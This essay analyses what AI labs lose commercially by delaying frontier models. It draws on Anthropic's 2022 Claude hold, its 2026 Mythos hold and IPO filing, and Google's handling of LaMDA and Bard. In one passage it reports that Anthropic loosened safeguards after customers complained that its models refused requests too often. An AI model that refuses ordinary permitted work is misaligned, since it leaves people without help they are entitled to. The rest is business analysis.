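# What an AI lab loses commercially by delaying a frontier model

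## What a delay can cost, and why the cost is hard to measure

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to AI models and release new ones every few months. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models available at a given time. Before releasing one, a company tests it for dangerous abilities and behaviour, such as skill at hacking. When the results suggest that the model may be unsafe to release, the company can release it anyway, offer it only to selected customers, or hold it back while its staff work on the problem.

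The usual argument against holding back a model is that a lab that waits loses the market to labs that don't, so its managers override warnings to hold back. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made a related argument in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause from its safety policy. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, he told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that he also argued that one company's pause does not make the world safer while the rest of the industry races ahead. His argument was more about safety than sales, but it assumes that rivals will take the place of a lab that stops. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the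 bottom". None of these statements estimates the loss.

### The commercial penalty

The commercial penalty is what a company loses in business value by releasing later than it could have, compared with releasing on time:

$$P = V_{\text{on time}} - V_{\text{delayed}}$$

$V$ is the value of the whole business, meaning all its future profits in today's money. If a company would be worth $500 billion with an on-time release and $495 billion after a three-month delay, the penalty is $5 billion, or 1 percent. $P$ can be negative if waiting helps the company avoid a disaster.

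Only one of the two values can be observed. Once a company has delayed, $V_{\text{on time}}$ is a counterfactual, so it has to be estimated.

The formula also leaves out harm to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company must publish before selling shares to the public, states that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against a stated public purpose. A positive penalty alone therefore does not determine whether such a company should wait.

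### How labs earn money

Anthropic is the best-documented case because it filed its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*, and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. It sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), and unlike Google it has no other large business to offset a bad quarter. Its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, individual subscribers, and cloud companies that resell its models.

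Pay-per-use is by far Anthropic's largest source of revenue. Businesses pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) puts this revenue at about $13.1 billion, roughly 80 percent of the first-half total. Many of the contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so a delayed model could reduce revenue within weeks. A software team that finds a rival's model better at its work can send its next request there. Anthropic has tried to move businesses onto multi-year contracts that offer lower prices in return for fixed minimum spending. As of June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than the $11.6 billion that Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports it earned between April and June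 alone.

Subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee until they cancel, so a late model should reduce subscription revenue more slowly, through cancellations and people who never sign up. It may also reduce business sales. Anthropic described individual users to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, meaning that people try Claude, Anthropic's model, on their own and then press their employers to buy it. Losing a subscriber in spring could therefore mean missing out on a business contract in autumn, and nobody would trace that loss to the delay.

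Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude to their own cloud customers while offering competing models. Anthropic warned investors that these companies could favour their own products in price, placement or access to computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Resale probably lowers the switching cost, meaning the money, work or habit a customer gives up by changing suppliers. A business that buys Claude through a cloud company can try that company's own model without opening a new account. It can return just as easily once the delayed model is out, so it is hard to say in advance whether resale makes a delay more or less expensive.

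### Five ways a delay costs money

The most obvious cost of a delay is the revenue a lab misses while it holds the model back. More than 80 percent of a recent quarter's revenue at Anthropic came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. That share overstates what a delay would cost, because without the new models customers would have spent some of the same money on older ones. Losing the rest would still hurt, because a lab's costs barely fall when its revenue does. Kahn reported that Anthropic had at least $475 billion of commitments to buy computing power, much of which it owes even if its customers use little.

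Some customers may leave for good, and the lab then loses their future growth in spending as well. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September 2026. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that this means a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who cut back or left. Growth like that can't last, but while it does, losing a customer costs far more than that customer's current bill. Two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic, and losing either would cost more than losing thousands of small ones. However, Yeni Şafak observed that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long, which suggests that customers who leave easily may also return easily.

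A delay may make capital more expensive or harder to raise. Labs commit money to data centres years before the revenue arrives, and Anthropic told investors that slower growth than expected could strain its cash and raise the risk of default. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* describes how this might start: OpenAI releases a stronger product, and analysts conclude that Anthropic is slow and too safe. The risk varies by lab. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted $131 billion on hand at Anthropic before it sold any shares to the public. With that much money, a company does not need new investors to get through a delay of a few weeks, but a small lab between funding rounds might.

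A delay may also lead some staff to leave, but it may help keep others, so the net effect is unclear. Ambitious researchers may prefer a lab whose work reaches the public, while others choose a lab for its caution. The State of AI describes a researcher named Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and left the same year, saying that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. A premature release would give researchers like him a reason to leave.

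Finally, a delay can slow the lab's own research. Labs use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that it will lose to rivals unless AI systems come to do much of the work of improving their successors. If a delay keeps a model from the company's own researchers, later models may slip too. But withholding a finished model from customers need not slow development. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model, "Model 2", that appeared to be stronger than the best one it offered, and that the company was not slowing development broadly. By contrast, postponing pretraining, the first and most compute-heavy stage of building a model, loses no sales at first but can set back everything that follows.

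### What waiting saves

$V_{\text{on time}}$ includes the chance that a model released on schedule goes wrong. Anthropic told investors that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" if dangerous abilities were discovered after release. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, also cited legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs and damage to the trust of business customers. Anthropic warned that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

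These savings reduce the penalty. Suppose that releasing with an unresolved red flag carries a 2 percent chance of an incident that would cost the company $50 billion, and that a hold removes the entire risk. The hold then saves $1 billion on average. If it costs $3 billion through the five channels, the penalty is $2 billion.

In practice nobody knows the 2 percent. The saving is also capped, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth, and damage beyond that point falls on other people and is not counted in $P$. Some of the benefit of caution goes to competitors, too. Anthropic acknowledged, in a statement quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier lab could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation to the whole industry. A careful lab therefore protects its rivals a little,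 but it loses some revenue to them and remains exposed to their carelessness. One lab probably loses more by waiting alone than the industry would lose if every lab waited.

### Temporary and lasting loss

A delay can cause a temporary loss, which ends when the model comes out and revenue climbs back to where it would have been, or a lasting loss of customers, staff or market position. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a week and has a new model that would immediately raise this to $130 million, but it holds the model for ten weeks.

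| | Weekly revenue, weeks 1–10 | Weekly revenue afterwards | Total missed after one year | Total missed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released on time | $130m | $130m | none | none |
| Late, catches up | $100m | $130m | $300m | $300m |
| Late, stays behind | $100m | $120m | $720m | $1,240m |

If some customers only postponed their projects, the lab that catches up also recovers part of its $300 million loss. The lab that stays behind misses another $10 million every week until the gap closes. Both late labs have the same revenue during the ten-week hold, so nobody can tell from revenue in those weeks whether a lab will catch up or stay behind.

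A model's short commercial life makes a delay more costly but can also shorten its effects. If a model earns most of its money in its first six months, a six-week hold uses up nearly a quarter of that time, but the lab can recover with its next model if that one arrives on schedule. If the whole calendar slips by six weeks, the lab stays behind its own plan even if no customer holds the delay against it. Amodei called a six-week training delay "substantial" because US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

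### Why the evidence is thin

Researchers can compare many late product launches in other industries, but only a handful of frontier model delays, and the companies chose those delays. A lab with a comfortable lead has less to lose by waiting, so the delays that happened were probably among the cheaper ones. A lab that expected to lose heavily would have released on time, leaving no delay to study.

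Rising revenue during a hold is also weak evidence that the hold cost nothing. Amodei has written that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", a remark quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In the middle of the hold, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's run rate, which is the latest month's or weeks' revenue scaled up to a full year, had reached $30 billion after rising 58 percent in March alone. The increase might have been larger with Mythos on sale, or about the same if Anthropic had no spare computing power to serve it. Fortune also cautioned that OpenAI and Anthropic calculate run rates differently, which makes them harder to compare.

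Slowing growth is no easier to attribute to a delay, because an analyst would first have to separate out the effects of other changes. Anthropic's revenue grew 145 percent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and then 45 percent in the third. Mowshowitz lists several possible reasons: customers disliked some Claude models, others objected to the data retention that came with the company's Fable model, OpenAI's Astra impressed people, and summer may be a slow season. Yeni Şafak reported that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July and that prices for Anthropic's Opus models fell 20 percent in September. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also loosening safeguards around that time, after customers complained about how often its models refused requests.

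Most of the figures come from people with a stake in them. A lab that wants credit for caution has reason to describe its delays as expensive, and one that is selling shares has reason to make them sound manageable. Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date for its postponed training run. The S-1 deserves more trust than an essay or a social media post, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. But its risk section lists things that could go wrong, and a company has every incentive to make that list long. Share prices aren't self-reported, but they move for many reasons on the same day.

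A good comparison would start from a planned release date that someone outside the company recorded before the delay. The reason for the delay would have to be unrelated to how well the model would sell, since a lab that holds back a weak model would have had poor sales anyway. The comparison would also need two similar groups of customers, one with the model on time and one without, and an independent measure such as the share of customers' spending on AI models that goes to the lab, as recorded in one data source. The measurements would have to continue well past the release, probably for a year or more, to separate a temporary loss from a lasting one.

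A restricted release, which makes a model available only to selected customers or partners, comes closest to providing the two groups needed for a comparison. But the company chooses who gets access. Anthropic's early partners for Mythos included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, and few of its other customers resemble them.

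## Anthropic keeps its first chatbot private in 2022

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, but it did not start selling Claude until March 2023. Amodei has since said that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably lost the lead in the consumer market because of it. If he is right, a delay of a year or less was enough to lose that lead. Anthropic had no paying Claude customers to lose at the time, but it could lose a first-mover advantage, the benefit a company keeps from entering a market before its rivals.

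### Anthropic's accounts of the decision

Anthropic wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published six days before Claude's release, that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research rather than offer it to the public. It said it was now releasing Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Selected outside researchers had access from 2022, according to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*.

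In *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*, Perrigo reported that Claude finished training in the summer of 2022. He wrote that ChatGPT launched about three months after the decision to hold Claude back, which would put that decision around the end of August. According to Perrigo, Amodei wanted more internal safety testing and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. Amodei told him he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

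Amodei told the story again in February 2026 on a podcast hosted by the investor Nikhil Kamath. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported that he held the chatbot back because he feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build AI systems safely. He said that once another company had released a chatbot, the race had begun and Anthropic could release its own. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months. According to NDTV, he also called the wait expensive and said that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI by waiting.

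The dates may all be right, since Anthropic could have trained an early version in the spring and finished the chatbot in the summer. Anthropic held the model back for six months before ChatGPT appeared if it was ready in May, or three months if it was ready at the end of August. The company then took another three and a half months to release Claude, although by Amodei's account its reason for waiting had gone. It may have needed that time to turn a research model into a product.

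Anthropic's explanation for holding back Claude shifted in emphasis over the years. The 2023 essay warned in general terms that rapid progress could trigger competitive races, but it attributed the decision to a wish to be thoughtful about demonstrating advanced abilities. By 2026 the main reason given was fear of a race. The stated commercial loss also grew. Anthropic mentioned none in 2023, Perrigo wrote in 2024 that the decision had likely cost billions of dollars, and Amodei spoke in 2026 of losing the lead in a market. Perrigo gave no calculation. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was $3.7 billion, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*, a Romanian article that relays Reuters reporting, so "billions" makes more sense as lost company value than as missed sales.

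The stated reasons for the decision and the claims about its cost come from Anthropic's publications, its executives' interviews, or a journalist who relied on those interviews. Anthropic also benefits if people believe the wait was expensive, because outsiders could infer little about its sincerity from a delay that cost nothing. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, included the release of language models among its case studies of costly signals, which are statements or actions that put the sender's money, reputation or political standing at stake. Perrigo reported that many people in the AI safety community treated the decision as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. That reputation probably helped the company hire, which would have offset part of the cost.

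### Whether the delay slowed the race

Rumours of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot, Claude, reached OpenAI in mid-November 2022, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report in Daily Sabah. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and ChatGPT came out about two weeks later. OpenAI officials had earlier considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with GPT-4, the company's next large model.

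If the four people are right, Anthropic's private chatbot brought ChatGPT's release forward by up to three and a half months. Amodei's claim that the world gained time could still be true, because the two claims compare what happened with different alternatives. If Anthropic would otherwise have released Claude at the end of August 2022, withholding it delayed the start of the race by about three months. But if Anthropic had never built Claude, or had kept it completely secret, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release ChatGPT, and the race would have started later than it did.

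The evidence for this is fairly weak. The four people are anonymous and spoke more than three years after the event. OpenAI employees were also working on a "super-assistant" and, separately, on a chat interface before the rumours arrived, so the company might have released something before March anyway.

Amodei compared his decision to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. The Reuters account suggests a different situation. OpenAI seems to have been in no great hurry until it thought a rival was close to releasing a chatbot, but the rival was in fact holding back. In a prisoner's dilemma, knowing this would have made no difference to OpenAI, but if Altman's main worry was coming second, he might have kept to a later date had he known Anthropic's plans. He probably would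 not have believed a private assurance from people who had left his company after falling out with him. But a lab that holds back in secret leaves its rivals under as much pressure to release as if it were about to launch.

### Revenue after the release

Anthropic earned $41 million in 2023, its first year of selling Claude. OpenAI had a large lead by then, and the table shows how that lead changed over the next two years. Anthropic's yearly revenue comes from its IPO filing, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and OpenAI's comes from Mediafax. Three of the four run rates come from Weber and Renbarger's *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap* (2025). The fourth, OpenAI's expected run rate for the end of 2025, is Altman's figure, from Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*.

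| | Anthropic | OpenAI | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2024 | $386m | $3.7bn | 9.6 times |
| Run rate, end of 2024 | about $1bn | $5.5bn | 5.5 times |
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59bn | over $12bn (forecast from May 2025) | about 2.6 times |
| Run rate expected for end of 2025 | $9bn | $20bn | about 2.2 times |

The table probably makes Anthropic look somewhat larger than it was. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, then passes part of it to the cloud company. OpenAI counts only what remains after paying Microsoft. Anthropic told Reuters that its method follows established accounting practice because it is the main seller and the cloud companies only distribute its product. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, alleged in a memo to staff that Anthropic had overstated its run rate by billions of dollars, according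 to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026).

In December 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue would quite possibly pass OpenAI's within a year, a forecast that Fortune (2026) later called prophetic. By Anthropic's way of counting, it probably passed OpenAI in March or April 2026. Anthropic's run rate rose 58 percent in March to reach $30 billion, so it must have been about $19 billion at the end of February, slightly below what Altman had expected OpenAI to have in December. To stay ahead through March, OpenAI would have needed to grow by half since the end of 2025. Dresser's memo dates from April, which is consistent with this timing. By OpenAI's way of counting, Anthropic passed it later, or perhaps not at all that spring.

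Ross Hendricks, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's monster IPO is coming. Here's what to know* (2026), thought in October that Anthropic had stayed ahead. Mowshowitz thought it had lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter, so its lead may have been narrow by autumn.

Valuations measure the commercial penalty more directly than revenue does, because the penalty is a loss of company value. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, and OpenAI at $300 billion, nearly five times as much. By that autumn the figures were $183 billion and about $500 billion. In May 2026 Anthropic reached $965 billion, close to the roughly $1 trillion that OpenAI was seeking for its IPO. The wait in 2022 therefore did not keep Anthropic permanently smaller than OpenAI. It could still have reduced Anthropic's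 value, because Anthropic might have been worth far more than either company if it had also won the consumer market.

### Consumers and business customers

Anthropic did not catch up in the consumer market. Mediafax reported in 2025 that Claude's consumer traffic was 2 percent of ChatGPT's. In December 2025, Asianet Newsable put Claude's monthly users at one fortieth of ChatGPT's. These figures are consistent with Amodei's description of a lasting loss. Weber and Renbarger wrote in September 2025, two and a half years after Claude's release, that the company still had to prove its appeal to consumers.

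Among businesses, however, OpenAI's share of usage fell from half in 2023 to 25 percent by late 2025, when Anthropic had 32 percent, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025). Reuters attributed the reversal to a powerful update of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in late 2025. Releasing its chatbot after ChatGPT does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much with these customers, at least not for long.

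The consumer loss may have helped Anthropic in the business market. A small company with a popular chatbot has to use staff and computing power to serve it. Without one, Anthropic could put more of both into programming. OpenAI, which had the popular chatbot, was moving resources into its own programming tool in 2026 to catch up. But Anthropic was selling to businesses from the start, with early partners in March 2023 that included Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, and it might well have done so even with a popular chatbot of its own.

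### Whether an earlier Claude would have won

Amodei's statement of the cost assumes that Claude could have taken the place that ChatGPT took. ChatGPT's launch offers some support for this. OpenAI released it as a "low-key research preview", and many employees did not notice. Willison (2023), quoting a report in *The Atlantic*, notes that staff who bet on the number of users in the first week guessed 100,000 at most, and that ChatGPT had a million within five days. It did not need a big launch because people tried it and told others about it, and they might have done the same for a chatbot from a company they had never heard of.

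Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable model available to the public when it came out in March 2024, yet a year later Claude still had a tiny share of consumer traffic. People may already have been in the habit of using ChatGPT, in which case Anthropic lost a lot by waiting. Or Anthropic may never have been good at selling to consumers, in which case an earlier release would have helped much less. Both explanations fit the traffic figures equally well, so the figures can't show how much Anthropic lost by waiting.

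Any head start would also have been short. If a rumour led OpenAI to produce ChatGPT in two weeks, a public Claude in August 2022 would probably have brought a response by September or October. Anthropic would then have faced a larger and better-known competitor, with perhaps a month or two of extra users as its advantage. A lead that small can still matter in markets where users draw in their friends. People have less reason to follow their friends to a chatbot they use alone, though habit would still have kept some early users.

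Money and computing power would also have limited Anthropic, which had around 40 employees and had just raised $580 million in April 2022. If a free Claude had attracted 100 million users and each had cost one dollar a month to serve, Anthropic would have spent the entire $580 million in under six months, with nothing left for training the next model. The one-dollar figure is an assumption, and at ten cents the money would have lasted almost five years. A popular chatbot would also have attracted investors. Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic in September 2023, after ChatGPT had set off a rush of investment in AI, and it might have done so sooner if Anthropic had started that rush. Even then, Anthropic would have needed time to obtain the computing power, and users who couldn't get a response would have gone elsewhere.

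The estimated loss also depends on whether one judges it from 2022 or from today. Suppose Claude had a one-in-ten chance of becoming what ChatGPT became. If that position would add $200 billion to Anthropic's value, the expected cost of waiting was $20 billion. But OpenAI's own staff did not foresee ChatGPT's success, and probably no one at Anthropic would have used a number like $200 billion in 2022. With a value of $1 billion, the expected cost falls to $100 million. This would still have been a lot of money for a company of that size, but much less than Amodei appears in hindsight to have turned down. The episode is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about whether a lab will accept a large and foreseeable loss for the sake of safety.

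Both the cost of withholding Claude and the benefit Amodei claims for it depend partly on how successful an early release would have been. If it would have been a great success, waiting was expensive but also delayed the rush that followed. If few people would have noticed it, waiting cost Anthropic little but did less to delay public enthusiasm. Claude might also have failed with the public and still frightened competitors into releasing their own chatbots, which is consistent with OpenAI's reaction to the rumours. In that case, Anthropic delayed the rush by a few months at very little cost to itself.

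## Google holds back LaMDA, then hurries out Bard

Google had a working chatbot about two years before Anthropic did but, like Anthropic, let OpenAI release one first. Google's researchers described the chatbot, Meena, in a 2020 paper and later renamed it LaMDA. Google did not open a general-purpose chatbot to the public until March 2023, the same month Anthropic released Claude. In 2022 Anthropic was a startup without paying customers, while Google ran the world's dominant search engine and depended on search advertising. Google therefore had far more to lose from a bad release, though it also had far more money to catch up if it released late.

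Holding back LaMDA and rushing out Bard each hurt Google commercially. People often combine the two losses, which overstates the loss from the delay.

### The requests to release Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google-owned YouTube, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal report from March 2023, says that he and his colleagues trained it on 40 billion words of public social media conversations. They asked Google to release it, if only in the limited way that OpenAI had released GPT-2, an early language model that researchers could use before the public could. Google's leadership refused because Meena did not meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until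 2020. The seven principles, which Google announced in 2018, require, among other things, that its AI avoid unfair bias and that staff test it for safety.

Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the Transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to give outside researchers access, to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month, and later to offer a public demonstration. The Assistant team experimented with LaMDA, but executives did not release a public version. In May 2021 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, played two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at Google's annual conference. In one, LaMDA answered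 questions as if it were the dwarf planet Pluto.

When the two researchers prepared to leave, Pichai asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character Technologies, whose service, Character.AI, lets people chat with invented or historical characters. Shazeer later said they decided they would probably "have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

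Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its conference in May 2022, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed the chatbot was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan when his claim caused controversy among its staff. Google fired him that year, saying his concerns lacked merit and that he had broken its data-security policies. In August 2022 the company let the public try LaMDA in an app named AI Test Kitchen, which limited users to structured scenarios, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* (2022).

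### Why Google refused

A Google spokesman told the Journal that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for "various reasons" over the years. Current and former employees gave several, including executives' fear for Google's reputation after years of public arguments about its AI. One of those arguments concerned Timnit Gebru, a researcher who said Google had fired her in 2020 over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA. Google denied firing her. Another warning was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users provoked it into supporting Hitler.

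Accuracy was a more practical problem. Tools that Google built on LaMDA sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. TheWrap's December 2022 analysis, *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, pointed out that such errors are worse for a search company than for others, because people come to it for correct answers and a chatbot sounds confident even when it is wrong.

The search business gave Google a reason to wait. Google earns money when people click on advertisements next to their search results, and nobody knew how to fit advertisements into a conversation. A chatbot that answered every question would also give people less reason to click. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, called this a case of the innovator's dilemma, Clayton Christensen's idea that a successful company neglects a new technology because it would undercut the product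 it already sells. Google's managers also worried about news sites and other publishers, which would lose visitors if a chatbot summarised their pages.

All these concerns favoured waiting, so the decision does not show how much safety mattered. Google was partly protecting its advertising revenue from its own chatbot, so the case is weak evidence that a company will give up money for safety. It is better evidence of what a long wait costs, whatever the motive.

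Employees raised that cost at a company-wide meeting about a week after ChatGPT came out. Newsio (2022) reports that one of the most popular questions was whether Google had missed an opportunity, since it had had LaMDA for a while. Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, replied that Google had similar technology but that a mistake would hurt it more, because people have to trust the answers they get from Google. According to Entrepreneur, Dean cited "reputational risk" and said the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup".

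Their argument about the commercial penalty is sound. If a Google chatbot gave absurd answers, people might start to doubt Google's search results. OpenAI had no search engine and did not face that risk, so waiting protected Google more than it would have protected OpenAI. But Google now stood to lose more by waiting. TheWrap argued in the same month that Google's reasons for secrecy had weakened, because a long delay could now cede the market. It added that ChatGPT would draw criticism that Google would otherwise have faced, and would teach people to be somewhat sceptical of chatbots, which made a later release by Google safer.

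Accounts also differ on whether Google had a finished product to withhold. Lemoine told TheWrap that LaMDA "would smoke ChatGPT" if Google released it. Google's spokesman said there was a big gap between a research prototype and a reliable product that people could safely use every day. Fortune (2023) described an unreleased Google writing assistant that produced dull, cliché-ridden sentences when writers tried it. What Google released in 2023 supported the spokesman's account more than Lemoine's.

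### The code red and the rush to release Bard

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red", an internal emergency, over ChatGPT. They asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Search Engine Land's *Why a Google search revolution never happened*. The most detailed account of the following months is an April 2023 Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. The investigation, republished in Insurance Journal as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), describes a sudden change in the risks Google would accept. The employees said leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of new products as long as Google called them experiments.

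Google scores its products in several categories to decide whether they are ready for release. In December, Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance work, told its AI principles team that some compromises might be necessary. Engineers would still have to reach 100 percent on child safety, but she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. The Information reported that legal reviews of new features could now start and finish in a day, and that work that once took a quarter took a week.

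On February 6, 2023, Google announced its chatbot, Bard, one day before Microsoft was due to show a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In Google's promotional material, Bard answered a question about the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries by crediting it with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken years earlier. Reuters reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of its market value that day, roughly 8 percent of the $1.2 trillion valuation TheWrap had given in December. Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of the chatbot, later called the error "an innocent mistake", according to Quartz. Staff questioned Pichai about the company's AI plans at another meeting in early March, after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) described as "demoralizing".

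Google had meanwhile asked employees to test Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third that its answers on scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February an employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in an internal group message that nearly 7,000 people saw.

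In March, members of Gennai's team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard might do harm and was unfit for release. Bloomberg's sources said Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards and labelled it an experiment. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees also told Bloomberg that Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

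In the statement, Gennai disputes who made the decision but does not deny that the reviewers found Bard unready or that the company released it anyway. The case is therefore one of the better-documented examples of a company releasing a model despite a warning, even though most of Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and some probably had grievances.

Google's principles were the same in 2020 and 2023, but it became more willing to take risks because a competitor had a chatbot on the market. In 2020 it refused even a limited release of Meena, citing safety and fairness. In December 2022, days after Pichai and Dean had defended waiting, Gennai proposed accepting a fairness score well short of perfect, and Bard was public within four months of ChatGPT's launch. Google's own reviewers thought Bard was not ready, so a better chatbot does not explain the change.

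### What waiting cost and what rushing cost

Most of the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value is better understood as a loss from rushing, though it is often read as a loss from being late. Had Google held Bard for another two months and checked its advertisement, it would not have published the error. But investors may also have been reacting to Microsoft's announcement the day before, which made Google's search business look less secure, and that part of the fall is a cost of waiting. Fox Business noted that Microsoft's February preview also contained factual errors, yet Microsoft suffered no comparable fall, so the error alone probably does not explain the reaction to Bard.

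A one-day fall in market value is also a poor measure of money lost. It reflects how much investors lowered their estimate of a company's future profits that day, and they may revise that estimate a month later. Google's search revenue kept growing through 2023, so the demonstration does not seem to have driven away many users or advertisers.

The rush also hurt Google in other ways, most of them hard to measure in money. Ethics staff told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, and El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a research scientist, said he left in February 2023 because Google would not engage with ethical problems directly. Google was careless with later products too. Briefly's *The tables have turned* says that Google's AI search answers recommended putting glue on pizza. It also says that Pichai compared the first Bard to a souped-up Honda Civic in a race against sports cars.

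It is less clear what Google gained by hurrying. Bard was on the market nine months before Google unveiled Gemini in December 2023, a much stronger model after which the chatbot was later renamed, but few people chose Bard over ChatGPT in that time. The lasting benefit may have been organisational. Before the code red, some engineers had trouble getting access to Google's best models, and Nemade told Bloomberg that he saw positive changes resulting from the scare.

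The clearest cost of Google's delay is what it paid to bring back researchers who had left. In August 2024 it struck a deal worth about $2.7 billion with Character.AI, according to NDTV's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion To Rehire AI Genius To Co-Lead Gemini*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. OODA Loop's *Google Paid $2.7 Billion to Bring Back an AI Genius* reports that the payment was officially for a licence to the startup's technology, but many people inside Google saw it as the price of Shazeer's return. Shazeer came back as a vice president and one of the leaders of Gemini. He made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*. Brin, who helped arrange the deal, said at a conference around that time that Google had been too timid about releasing AI applications.

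De Freitas and other members of Character.AI's research team also moved to Google, about 30 of some 130 employees, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the startup's last funding round, which valued it at $1 billion. That price implies a valuation of about $2.5 billion, close to the reported total. In effect, Google paid the price of a full takeover without acquiring the company or hiring most of its staff.

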